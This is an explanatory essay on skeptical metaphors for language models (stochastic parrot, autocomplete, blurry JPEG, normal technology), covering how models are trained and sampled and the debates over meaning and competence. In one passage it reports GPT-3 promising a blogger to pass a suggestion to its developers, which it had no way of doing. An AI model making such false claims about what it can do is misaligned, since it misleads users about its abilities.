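# Deflationary images of AI: stochastic parrots, autocomplete, blurry JPEGs and normal technology

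## Language models and the images skeptics use for them

A deflationary image of AI is a comparison meant to make the technology seem less mind-like or less exceptional than its promoters or alarmists suggest. Four are common: a language model is a stochastic parrot, an autocomplete or a blurry JPEG of the web, and AI as a whole is a normal technology.

Skeptics offer deflationary images of AI in reply to more colourful ones. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* recounts how Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and two colleagues opened a history of AI in 1977 with the golem of Jewish legend. National Affairs' *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* quotes Elon Musk, who in the 2010s likened work on AI to "summoning the demon". More recently, Swissinfo's *Frankenstein* compared the monster, which its maker assembles from human parts, with models that developers train on human texts. Skeptics usually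 answer by pointing to something ordinary. For instance, a physicist writing in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* observed that the supposed god stops when someone cuts the power or the cooling.

### How a chatbot is made

Every chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines language models by this task and traces the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949. Its definition also covers models that fill a gap using the text on both sides of it.

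Developers begin by fixing a vocabulary of text units called tokens. One common method starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Short common words end up as single tokens, while longer ones are split into pieces. For example, the scheme OpenAI used for GPT-3 splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Each token then gets a number, so that the model can process text using arithmetic.

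The oldest way to estimate the probabilities is to count. A bigram model is a table of how often each word follows each other word, and longer versions (trigram, 4-gram, 5-gram) count longer runs. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) explains that such a table is enough to run a phone's autocomplete, which offers a few likely words to tap. It can't produce an essay, because the calculation uses only the last few words. It also has no useful entry for a run of words that nobody has written before. Neural networks avoid this problem by approximating the probabilities instead of looking them up. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017 and can relate tokens to one another across a long passage.

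Given the unfinished sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at", a real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. This simplified example considers only four continuations, with invented probabilities in the second column below.

| Next token | Model's probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 50% | 68% | 38% |
| eight | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| dawn | 15% | 6% | 21% |
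| random | 5% | 1% | 12% |

Software now draws one token, as if with a weighted die, in a step called sampling. Over a hundred runs "noon" will come up about fifty times and "random" about five, which is why the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Developers adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 this means squaring each probability. The square for "noon" is 0.25 and the four squares add up to 0.365, so the probability of "noon" rises from 50% to 0.25 divided by 0.365, or 68%. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and as *T* approaches zero the software picks "noon" every time. High temperatures make the less likely tokens come up more often.

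The drawn token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. "O'clock" is likely after "eight" but very unlikely after "dawn". The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "eight" has a probability of 0.30, and "o'clock" has a probability of 0.6 after it, then "eight o'clock" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.6, or 18%, at the start. An early draw can therefore affect all the text that follows, and the procedure doesn't include checking that text against a ferry timetable.

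The probabilities come from **pretraining**. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. At each position in a passage of training text, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty, −ln *p*. In the example, the penalty is 0.69 if the passage reads "leaves at noon", 1.90 if it reads "leaves at dawn" and 3.00 if it reads "leaves at random". The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. Developers can use so much text because it already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Bender and colleagues' table of models runs from BERT (340 million parameters, 16 gigabytes of text) through GPT-3 (175 billion, 570 gigabytes) to Google's Switch-C of 2021 (1.57 trillion, 745 gigabytes).

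After pretraining alone, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. **Post-training** changes this. Developers train the model further on example answers, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the reward can come from that check. "Reasoning" models, of which OpenAI's o1 (2024) was an early example, generate a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer.

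After post-training, the model still produces probabilities for the next token, and software still samples from them. But the probabilities are no longer only estimates of how a web document would continue, because training has also shifted them toward outputs that earned a reward. Given the ferry sentence, a post-trained chatbot might put most of its probability on tokens that begin a question about which island the user means.

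An **agent** is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, by software called a harness. The harness gives the model a text containing the task, some instructions and a description of the available tools. If the model generates tokens that request a tool, such as a search for the ferry company's timetable, the harness carries out the search, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Once a line reading "Departures: 08:00, 14:00" is in the text, the probability of "eight" might jump from 30% to 97%, although the model's parameters have not changed. Some harnesses also let the model run code, send messages or buy tickets, so its sampled tokens can lead to actions, and the results are added to the text it reads next.

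### Four images, 2021 to 2025

People coined the images at different points in this history, and the systems in front of them were different too.

Bender, a linguist, and Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, introduced the term *stochastic parrot* in a paper they presented with two co-authors in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They used it for a system that stitches word forms together without reference to meaning. GPT-3 was less than a year old at the time, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Researchers used several of the models in the paper's table, including BERT, mostly for tasks such as classifying text, not as chatbots.

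People borrowed the term *autocomplete* from phone keyboards, and by 2023 they commonly applied it to chatbots. By then ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had given the general public access to a post-trained model.

The *blurry JPEG* appeared on 9 February 2023, in a *New Yorker* article by the science fiction author Ted Chiang. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it the same day and summarized its argument that ChatGPT resembles a lossy compression algorithm that discards detail to save space, then fills the gaps with plausible text (Willison 2023). A week later, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) proposed concentrated orange juice as a better comparison. GPT-4 came out the following month.

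*Normal technology* is the most recent of the four images. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 15 April 2025, according to their newsletter of the same name. Reasoning models were already on the market, including o1, released the previous year, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. Narayanan and Kapoor were also already writing about agents and developers' difficulty making them reliable.

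The parrot, the autocomplete and the JPEG all describe what a model is or what goes on inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead place AI in a historical class with electricity and the internet, and argue from how such technologies spread. In their September 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", they add that the view covers everything people call AI and does not depend on language models. They also object to two readings of the title. They write that they are not sorting inventions into "normal" and "abnormal" ones, and that they do not regard themselves as AI skeptics, since they expect AI to have profound effects. Their image is deflationary only in comparison with the picture of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species, which they wrote the essay to oppose.

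Different evidence therefore bears on different images. An experiment on the inside of a model could count heavily against the stochastic parrot image without affecting the normal technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so in their view neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. If AI spread through the economy in two or three years, that would be a serious problem for their thesis, but it would not show whether a language model understands a sentence.

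Dates also matter because the phrase's target has changed. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that people now apply the parrot phrase to models that differ substantially from the ones in the original paper. A description that fits a pretrained text generator from 2021 may not fit a post-trained model that runs in a loop with a search engine and a code interpreter. Anyone who quotes the phrase today should say which system they mean.

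### What to ask of an image

Strictly speaking, a metaphor is neither true nor false. It highlights some features and obscures others, so people who want to highlight different features choose or invent a different metaphor. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) collects metaphors for ChatGPT, such as "calculator for words", from emails, Twitter threads and workshops run by the educators who wrote it. It also adds new metaphors for features they wanted to show that the existing ones missed. An appendix to *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) discusses where several such comparisons, including the parrot and the "noisy search engine", help and where they start to break down.

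The inferences people draw from a metaphor, rather than the metaphor itself, can be true or false. Most inferences from these four images answer one of four questions.

The images of the parrot, autocomplete and the JPEG suggest that a language model works by recombining, predicting or compressing text, respectively. Researchers can turn such suggestions into hypotheses. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* does this for the parrot by defining a "strong" version, on which a model's behaviour can "ultimately be explained in terms of token co-occurrence statistics" together with surface patterns such as those of syntax. The paper then gives models tasks based on constructed languages and states which pattern of results would make that explanation hard to maintain. Bender and colleagues worded their claim somewhat differently, so evidence against the strong version does not necessarily count against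 what they said.

*What can it do?* People often describe the mechanism in humble terms (it only predicts the next token) and conclude that the system cannot prove a theorem or find a bug. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a simple training task does not by itself limit what a system must learn to do the task well. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues against the parrot image that a machine's language may differ in kind from human speech without being worse. People also make the reverse mistake of taking an impressive result as proof that the mechanism must resemble a human mind. Of the four questions, this one is the easiest to test, and its answers go out of date fastest.

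Bender and colleagues deny that a language model has communicative intent, meaning something it is trying to get across to a listener. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Neither claim settles whether an agent trained with rewards and given a task will keep working toward an outcome when something blocks the way. Observers can find out by watching what it does, whatever they think about its inner life.

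*How should people treat it?* The answer depends on what people value and how much risk they accept, as well as on facts. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost first and to collect only as much data as they could document. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience and avoid drastic measures premised on superintelligence. They say explicitly that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. A reader can accept the description of AI in 2025, doubt the prediction, and still find the prescription sensible.

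## The stochastic parrot: form without meaning

People compared language models to parrots before the phrase "stochastic parrots" appeared. The philosopher Regina Rini used "statistical parrot" in 2020, in her contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays on OpenAI's new model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used "randomized parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell then put "stochastic parrots" in the title of their March 2021 paper, and it became the best-known version. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as when a language model draws a token. Parrots proverbially repeat phrases without knowing what they are about.

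Bender and colleagues gave most of the paper to other matters. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automatic search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. To explain bias, they looked at who writes the training text. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and Bender and colleagues expected this filter to also remove text from forums built by and for LGBTQ people. They said that developers who collect more text than anyone can describe take on "documentation debt". They also argued that fluent output misleads people, and gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli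 police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team at the time. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and her employment ended in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its security rules. The paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2026) wrote in *Stochastic Parrots* that Google had made the paper "an enormous news story" by firing her co-authors.

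"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot image late, in a passage on why people find a model's text coherent. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The same passage argues that no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text. In its account, readers supply the coherence because people who share a language can't help looking for a speaker behind the words.

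"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had some experimental support. In one study it cites, BERT scored 77% on a test of choosing the unstated premise of an argument, only three points below untrained people. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that words such as "not" no longer gave the answer away, BERT's score fell to chance. But the study covered only one model, from 2018, and one flawed test. For its general claim, the paper relied on a theoretical argument that Bender had published the year before.

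### Meaning as a link to something outside language

The argument grew out of a 2018 Twitter quarrel among researchers, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Bender and Koller (2020) set it out in full in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), concluding that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" means that they thought the conclusion followed from the definitions of the words, without the need for an experiment.

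They use *form* to mean anything about language that an observer can record, such as marks on paper, sounds or the bytes of a text file. *Meaning* is a relation that matches each expression with the communicative intents a speaker can use it to convey. Formally, it is a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of intents. Someone may say "The ferry leaves at noon" to inform a tourist, or to make a friend hurry up with the packing. Both intents are about things that are not words, such as a boat, a friend or a suitcase. Understanding the sentence means getting from the expression to the intent behind it, and listeners do this by combining its conventional meaning with what they know about the speaker and the situation.

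A training set made of text contains only the left-hand members of these pairs. Nobody can work out the pairing from those alone, however long the list and however good the statistics. This is the basis for the claim that scale would not help.

To illustrate the point, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs posted on GitHub and nothing else, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. It would be unreasonable to ask this model to run a program, because nothing in its training data connects a program to what happens when a computer executes it. They add that human infants don't seem to learn language from form alone either. In one experiment, babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings.

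Bender and Koller allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if developers added another kind of data to the text, to the extent that the added data represent what speakers intend. This exception had little practical importance in 2020, but it matters a good deal now that developers reward models for code that passes its tests. A model trained that way has learned partly from what programs do, so by Bender and Koller's standard it is no longer trained on form alone, at least for code. The tests don't teach it what text about unrelated subjects means.

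### The octopus

The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are each alone on a desert island and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and can never see the islands.

After listening for a long time, O can accurately predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and may come to treat them as more or less interchangeable. But if someone put a coconut and a rope in front of O, it could not tell which word named which object.

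O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Much of what A and B sent each other was chat about their day, mainly for company. O keeps this chat going by sending messages like B's.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for, so it could not follow the instructions even if it had the materials. But it knows that B tended to answer such messages with praise, so it sends some. A may well be content with that. If so, Bender and Koller argue, A alone gave the reply its meaning.

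Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and frantically asks B how to turn them into a weapon. O has never seen B answer a message like this, so it has no pattern to follow, and it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. O cannot help, and A dies without discovering the deception.

The story supports two conclusions, one about meaning and one about competence. The first is that O intends nothing about coconuts when it praises the catapult, however well A receives the message. The second is that O will eventually fail in a way A notices, because some tasks require a link between words and things that O lacks. Bender and Koller asserted both, and they treated O's failure with the bear as a sign that it lacks this link.

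The conclusion about competence has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2 and printed its continuations in an appendix, and none would have been much use to A. Today's chatbots respond with ordinary advice, such as to back away slowly and not to run. This is partly because they learn from far more text than O did. The cable carried two people's conversation, while a web-sized training set includes park notices, hunting manuals and survivors' accounts of bear attacks. With enough text of that sort, a system can produce useful advice on bears without having met one. This does not affect the conclusion about meaning, since Bender and Koller could still say that the reader gives the chatbot's advice its meaning, as they said of the praise for the catapult.

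### "Three plus five equals"

In another appendix, they made a testable prediction. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and found that it did not complete them reliably. The problem, they wrote, was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning a model that learns only by predicting text. They regarded arithmetic as a small world outside language, so to finish the sentence properly, a system would have to map the words to numbers and an operation, work out the result, and map that back to a word.

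There was already evidence against the prediction when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had published its report on GPT-3 in May, and GPT-3 was then a pure language model in their sense. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test, about 80% of the three-digit ones, a quarter of the four-digit ones and fewer than a tenth of the five-digit ones. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to two critics who had set GPT-3 a mathematics test, complained that the test targeted a known weakness with numbers beyond four digits. GPT-3 had not simply stored the answers, since OpenAI's researchers searched its training text for their three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them.

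The example was an odd choice in any case, because the sentence "three plus five equals eight" must occur many times on the web. Even a model that only repeated common strings should have produced it.

Bender and Koller had offered GPT-2's failure as evidence for their view, so a model's success must count as some evidence against it. They could fairly reply that outputting "eight" is not the same as grasping what eight is. But at the least, their argument about meaning was a poor guide to what a model trained on text would be able to do.

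### Bender's position in 2026

In a May 2026 post, Bender responded to several claims about the phrase "stochastic parrot." She intended it as a description of what language models are, not as an argument or a hypothesis, so she maintains that nobody can disprove it. Critics often point out that models produce sentences nobody has written before. She replies that "stochastic" already covers this, because a system that draws its output by chance will produce new combinations. She also allows that a model trained on both images and text may have a very thin understanding. This is consistent with her 2020 argument, because pictures are not linguistic form.

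Her co-author Mitchell (2026) had narrowed the phrase two months earlier in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She presents it as a guard against inferring intelligence from fluent language, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name." She does not apply it to AI systems in general.

Some people in the industry have applied the phrase to humans. Tyson, in *LLM?*, recalls a tweet by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender rejects the comparison, but not because she thinks people are always original. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* that people do reuse phrases they pick up from others, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them, and with communicative intent. Her slides for a talk (Bender, 2025) follow the question of whether a person might be "just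 a stochastic parrot" with definitions of dehumanization.

She is right that critics have often attacked a cruder claim than hers. But a description can be false even though it is neither an argument nor a hypothesis, as "a brown dog" is when the dog is black. To test her reply, we can ask of each part of the 2021 definition what a system would have to be like for the description not to fit.

The word "haphazardly" suggests that a model is right only by luck. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock answer to any question. Taken literally, this was false of GPT-3. OpenAI tested it on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. The most common sum, 99, comes up once in a hundred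 problems, so a guesser who ignored the question could expect to be right at most 1% of the time. GPT-3 answered every problem correctly. A more charitable reading is that training doesn't aim at truth, so a model's output is true only when likely text happens to be true. That is a reasonable account of pretraining, but it doesn't fit a model whose developers later rewarded correct answers. For this reason, The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects to calling current models stochastic parrots at all.

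The claim that a model combines forms it has observed rules out no text if the combinations can be new. A model's vocabulary includes single characters, so every possible text, including a proof of a new theorem or tomorrow's newspaper, is a combination of tokens the model has seen. We therefore can't infer from the claim that a model will fail at any particular task.

Only the denials rule anything out. If a model had an internal model of the world, the 2021 paper was wrong to say it had none, and researchers have run experiments to test this. If a model meant something by its words, "without any reference to meaning" would be wrong too. Bender's concession about images also makes it a question of fact whether the phrase fits a given system. If training on pictures can give a system even a thin understanding, the phrase fits some systems better than others. Many widely used chatbots now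 accept images.

That leaves communicative intent. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues proposed testing for it by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Nobody can hold a model accountable for what it says as they can a person. But the test is about responsibility, and a system may pass or fail it whether or not it can find the bug in a program. Bender's clarified position gives no grounds for predicting which tasks a model will fail.

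### Seven claims under one phrase

Most people who call a model a stochastic parrot do mean to predict something, but they don't all predict the same thing. In 2026, David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, separated seven claims that people make with the phrase and gave a verdict on each. The last column of the table, which is not his, shows whether each claim bears on what a model means or only on what it can do.

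| Claim | What it asserts | Manheim's verdict | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model only strings tokens together by transition statistics | Dead; it was true of n-gram models | Competence |
| Unreasoning | A model lacks the inner operations that make up reasoning, such as reflecting and revising | Hard to defend as a general factual claim; survives for those who insist on one particular inner process | Competence |
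| Optimization-artifact | Apparent reasoning is a brittle surface pattern that breaks on unfamiliar problems | "Very ill, or dying" | Competence |
| Frozen knowledge | A model can't revise beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training | Fails; an engineering limit at most | Competence |
| Social normative | Only someone answerable to others can give reasons | "Caged, rather than killed": about status, not ability | Meaning |
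| Teleological | Reasoning serves goals, and a model has none | Dead as a factual claim; otherwise a form of the spiritual claim | Agency, and meaning so far as it needs intent |
| Spiritual | A model lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | Beyond refutation; serious critics don't hold it | Meaning, for those who think meaning needs experience |

A transformer with a fixed window of text is formally a Markov chain, though Manheim says that language models are not Markovian. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, which for a transformer is everything in the window. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible full windows has more than 4,800 digits. No one could fill a table of that size by counting, which rules out the claim that a model works by looking up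 how often one word followed others. It isn't clear that Bender and her co-authors ever made that claim. Their paper distinguishes transformers from older models that used the previous five words or fewer, though Manheim thinks their definition describes the older kind.

Manheim's verdict on the claim that a model's knowledge is frozen depends on what counts as revising a belief. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, and an agent can write notes to a file and read them later. Defenders of the claim reply that this merely simulates revision, but Manheim sees no reason why an accurate simulation should not count. He is surely right for practical purposes, although users do notice the limits of a chatbot that loses a correction when the conversation ends.

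Manheim bases the verdicts about reasoning and brittleness partly on experiments with models' internal representations and on models' results in mathematics. For the verdict about goals, he relies on how models behave in agent harnesses. Even writers sympathetic to the parrot image have looked for a different image for such systems, such as the "stochastic flocks" of *on flocks*.

This division explains why arguments about the parrot go on so long. Manheim borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. A critic who loses the argument about brittleness can switch to accountability without appearing to change the subject. Some enthusiasts, in turn, refute the Markovian claim and conclude that models understand language, which does not follow.

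Surprisingly, as a commenter on Manheim's essay pointed out, the list has no separate entry for grounding, the link between words and the things they are about. Manheim mentions Bender and Koller's argument in a note, but the 2021 paper relied on that argument. Because it is about meaning, none of the four claims about competence addresses it.

### How words refer

Philosophers have a reply to that argument that does not depend on what models can do. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) begin with ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A logic student, Luke, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's, but the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that outputs the sentence is more like Luke or the ants.

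Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything substantive about him. Suppose Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and it was the false one. His single substantive belief about Peano then describes Gödel, but he still refers to Peano, or his message would not be false. On the view Mandelkern and Linzen take from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, his word refers to Peano because of its history. Luke got it from a community whose use of it leads back, person by person, to Peano, whereas the ants got theirs from nobody. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it puts what fixes reference outside the speaker's head.

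Putnam's examples support the same conclusion. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, and some can't name a single difference between them. Yet if they point at an elm and say "beech", they are wrong about the tree, because their word refers to whatever the experts call a beech.

A model's training text is therefore more than bare form, because it consists of words that people used to talk about things. The words have that history whether or not the model has access to it. If a model counts as a member of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano even though the model has no eyes or hands. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled whether it does count, but they think appearances favour it, since chatbots use language in ordinary ways. They accept that a model trained on the text of many communities may refer less determinately than a person does.

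Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a note that their argument weakens Bender and Koller's case less than it may seem to. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can *learn* how forms relate to meanings, and their notion of meaning was broader than reference. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself does. In the octopus example, O picked up "coconut" from two people who had handled coconuts, so an externalist could well grant that its messages refer to coconuts. But O still could not pick a coconut out from a pile of fruit. Reference of this kind is easy to achieve, even for people who can't tell apart the trees they name, and it brings no competence with it.

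In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill start from the theory that a concept's meaning lies mostly in how it relates to other concepts. Someone who knows that Tuesday follows Monday, precedes Wednesday and comes round every seven days knows most of what there is to know about it, and there is no object to point at. Many words are partly like this, including "uncle", "debt" and "prime number". A model can learn relations among words from text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models probably capture an important part of meaning, and that researchers can't determine how much from the training task alone but would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another.

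The obvious objection is that a web of relations among words might be perfectly consistent without connecting the words to anything in the world. Putnam's story of Twin Earth illustrates the problem. On a planet otherwise like ours, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw all the same inferences with the word "water", but the word refers to XYZ there and to H₂O here. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that inferences are not enough to fix reference.

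The two replies address different parts of the problem. On an externalist view, a model's words can refer even if the model understands nothing, while Piantadosi and Hill offer an account of something closer to understanding and leave reference aside. A defender of models can hold both views, but then has to accept that neither fully explains meaning on its own. Bender and Koller would still object that neither supplies an intent to communicate.

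Externalism only partly resolves the question of intent. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demand that a speaker intend to refer to whatever fits the speaker's own beliefs, because Luke means to talk about whoever proved the theorem but still ends up talking about Peano. Kripke kept a weaker condition, that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A student copying Peano's name off a blackboard meets this condition without thinking about Peano. But it still requires an intention, and a model's score on a logic or arithmetic test does not show whether the model has it.

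## Autocomplete: predicting the next word

People who call a chatbot autocomplete usually add a qualifier to allow for the difference in scale, as in "glorified autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete" or "autocomplete on steroids". In January 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told the journalist Ezra Klein that such systems were "just trying to autocomplete our sentences". He argued that larger models had improved in some ways but were still unreliable and untruthful because they had no models of the world. The Cleverest's blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) recommended the interview and printed a conversation with GPT-3. The model's replies included denials that it was intelligent and, later, that it was a fancy version of autocomplete. They also included a promise to pass a suggestion on to its developers, which it had no way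 of doing.

The phrase accurately describes how software produces a reply. Marcus also used it to explain a weakness, as do most people who repeat it. That explanation needs a further argument that the way a model learns or generates text will make it do certain things badly.

### Traces of the training task

The best argument of this kind comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the words before it. They reason about models as biologists reason about animals, by considering the problems that shaped their abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. Language models developed to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected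 them to do better on tasks that are common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely string of words, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. A shift of 13 places, known as rot-13, is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping some words for unlikely ones, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three take the same steps to decode. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, which were the least likely.

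Bayes' rule suggests why. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), or roughly how well the output fits the input times how common that output is in general. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so fit alone should determine the answer, but a model that decodes imperfectly leaves several candidates open, and then how common each one is also matters. In one test message, GPT-4 decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". To use invented numbers, if the model's decoding favoured "Annathon" by 9 to 1 but "Annabeth" were 100 times more common in text, "Annabeth" would be favoured overall by 100 to 9, a probability of 92%. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates these two quantities, only that it should behave much as if it did.

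The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. In another example, it counted a list of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in writing than 29.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. They explicitly did not claim that models can't do the harder tasks. They used plain prompts and acknowledged that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy considerably.

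A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, where earlier models had done much worse. But it used far more tokens on the second letters. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

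So the effect persisted after reinforcement learning, at least in 2024. It may now be hard to find on tasks this simple, because o1 already scored almost perfectly on several of them. McCoy and colleagues also suggested letting models run Python code as a remedy, and many agents now do so. This helps because a short script decodes an unlikely sentence as reliably as a likely one.

### The argument from compounding error

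Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more sweeping claim. His slides for a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), declare that language models of this kind "are doomed". Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if no token does so, which gives

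P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being right. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it takes for granted: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a model can't recover from them. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

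Whether the formula applies depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model generates "three plus five is nine; no, eight". If "nine" was an error, then models can recover from errors and the formula doesn't apply. LeCun seems to use a stricter definition, in which a token is an error only if no correct answer can follow it. This rules out recovery by definition, but it also means that "nine" was not an error and that *e* must be much smaller than the rate of ordinary slips. The slides don't include an estimate of *e*.

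The arithmetic changes considerably if the text can get back on track after an error. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If the chance of slipping off is 0.1% per token and the chance of getting back is 1%, the text is on track 91% of the time in the long run, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001). This figure is the same after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000. Miranda proposes checking which formula fits real systems, particularly those that use a program to check each step of a proof, but gives no results in the post.

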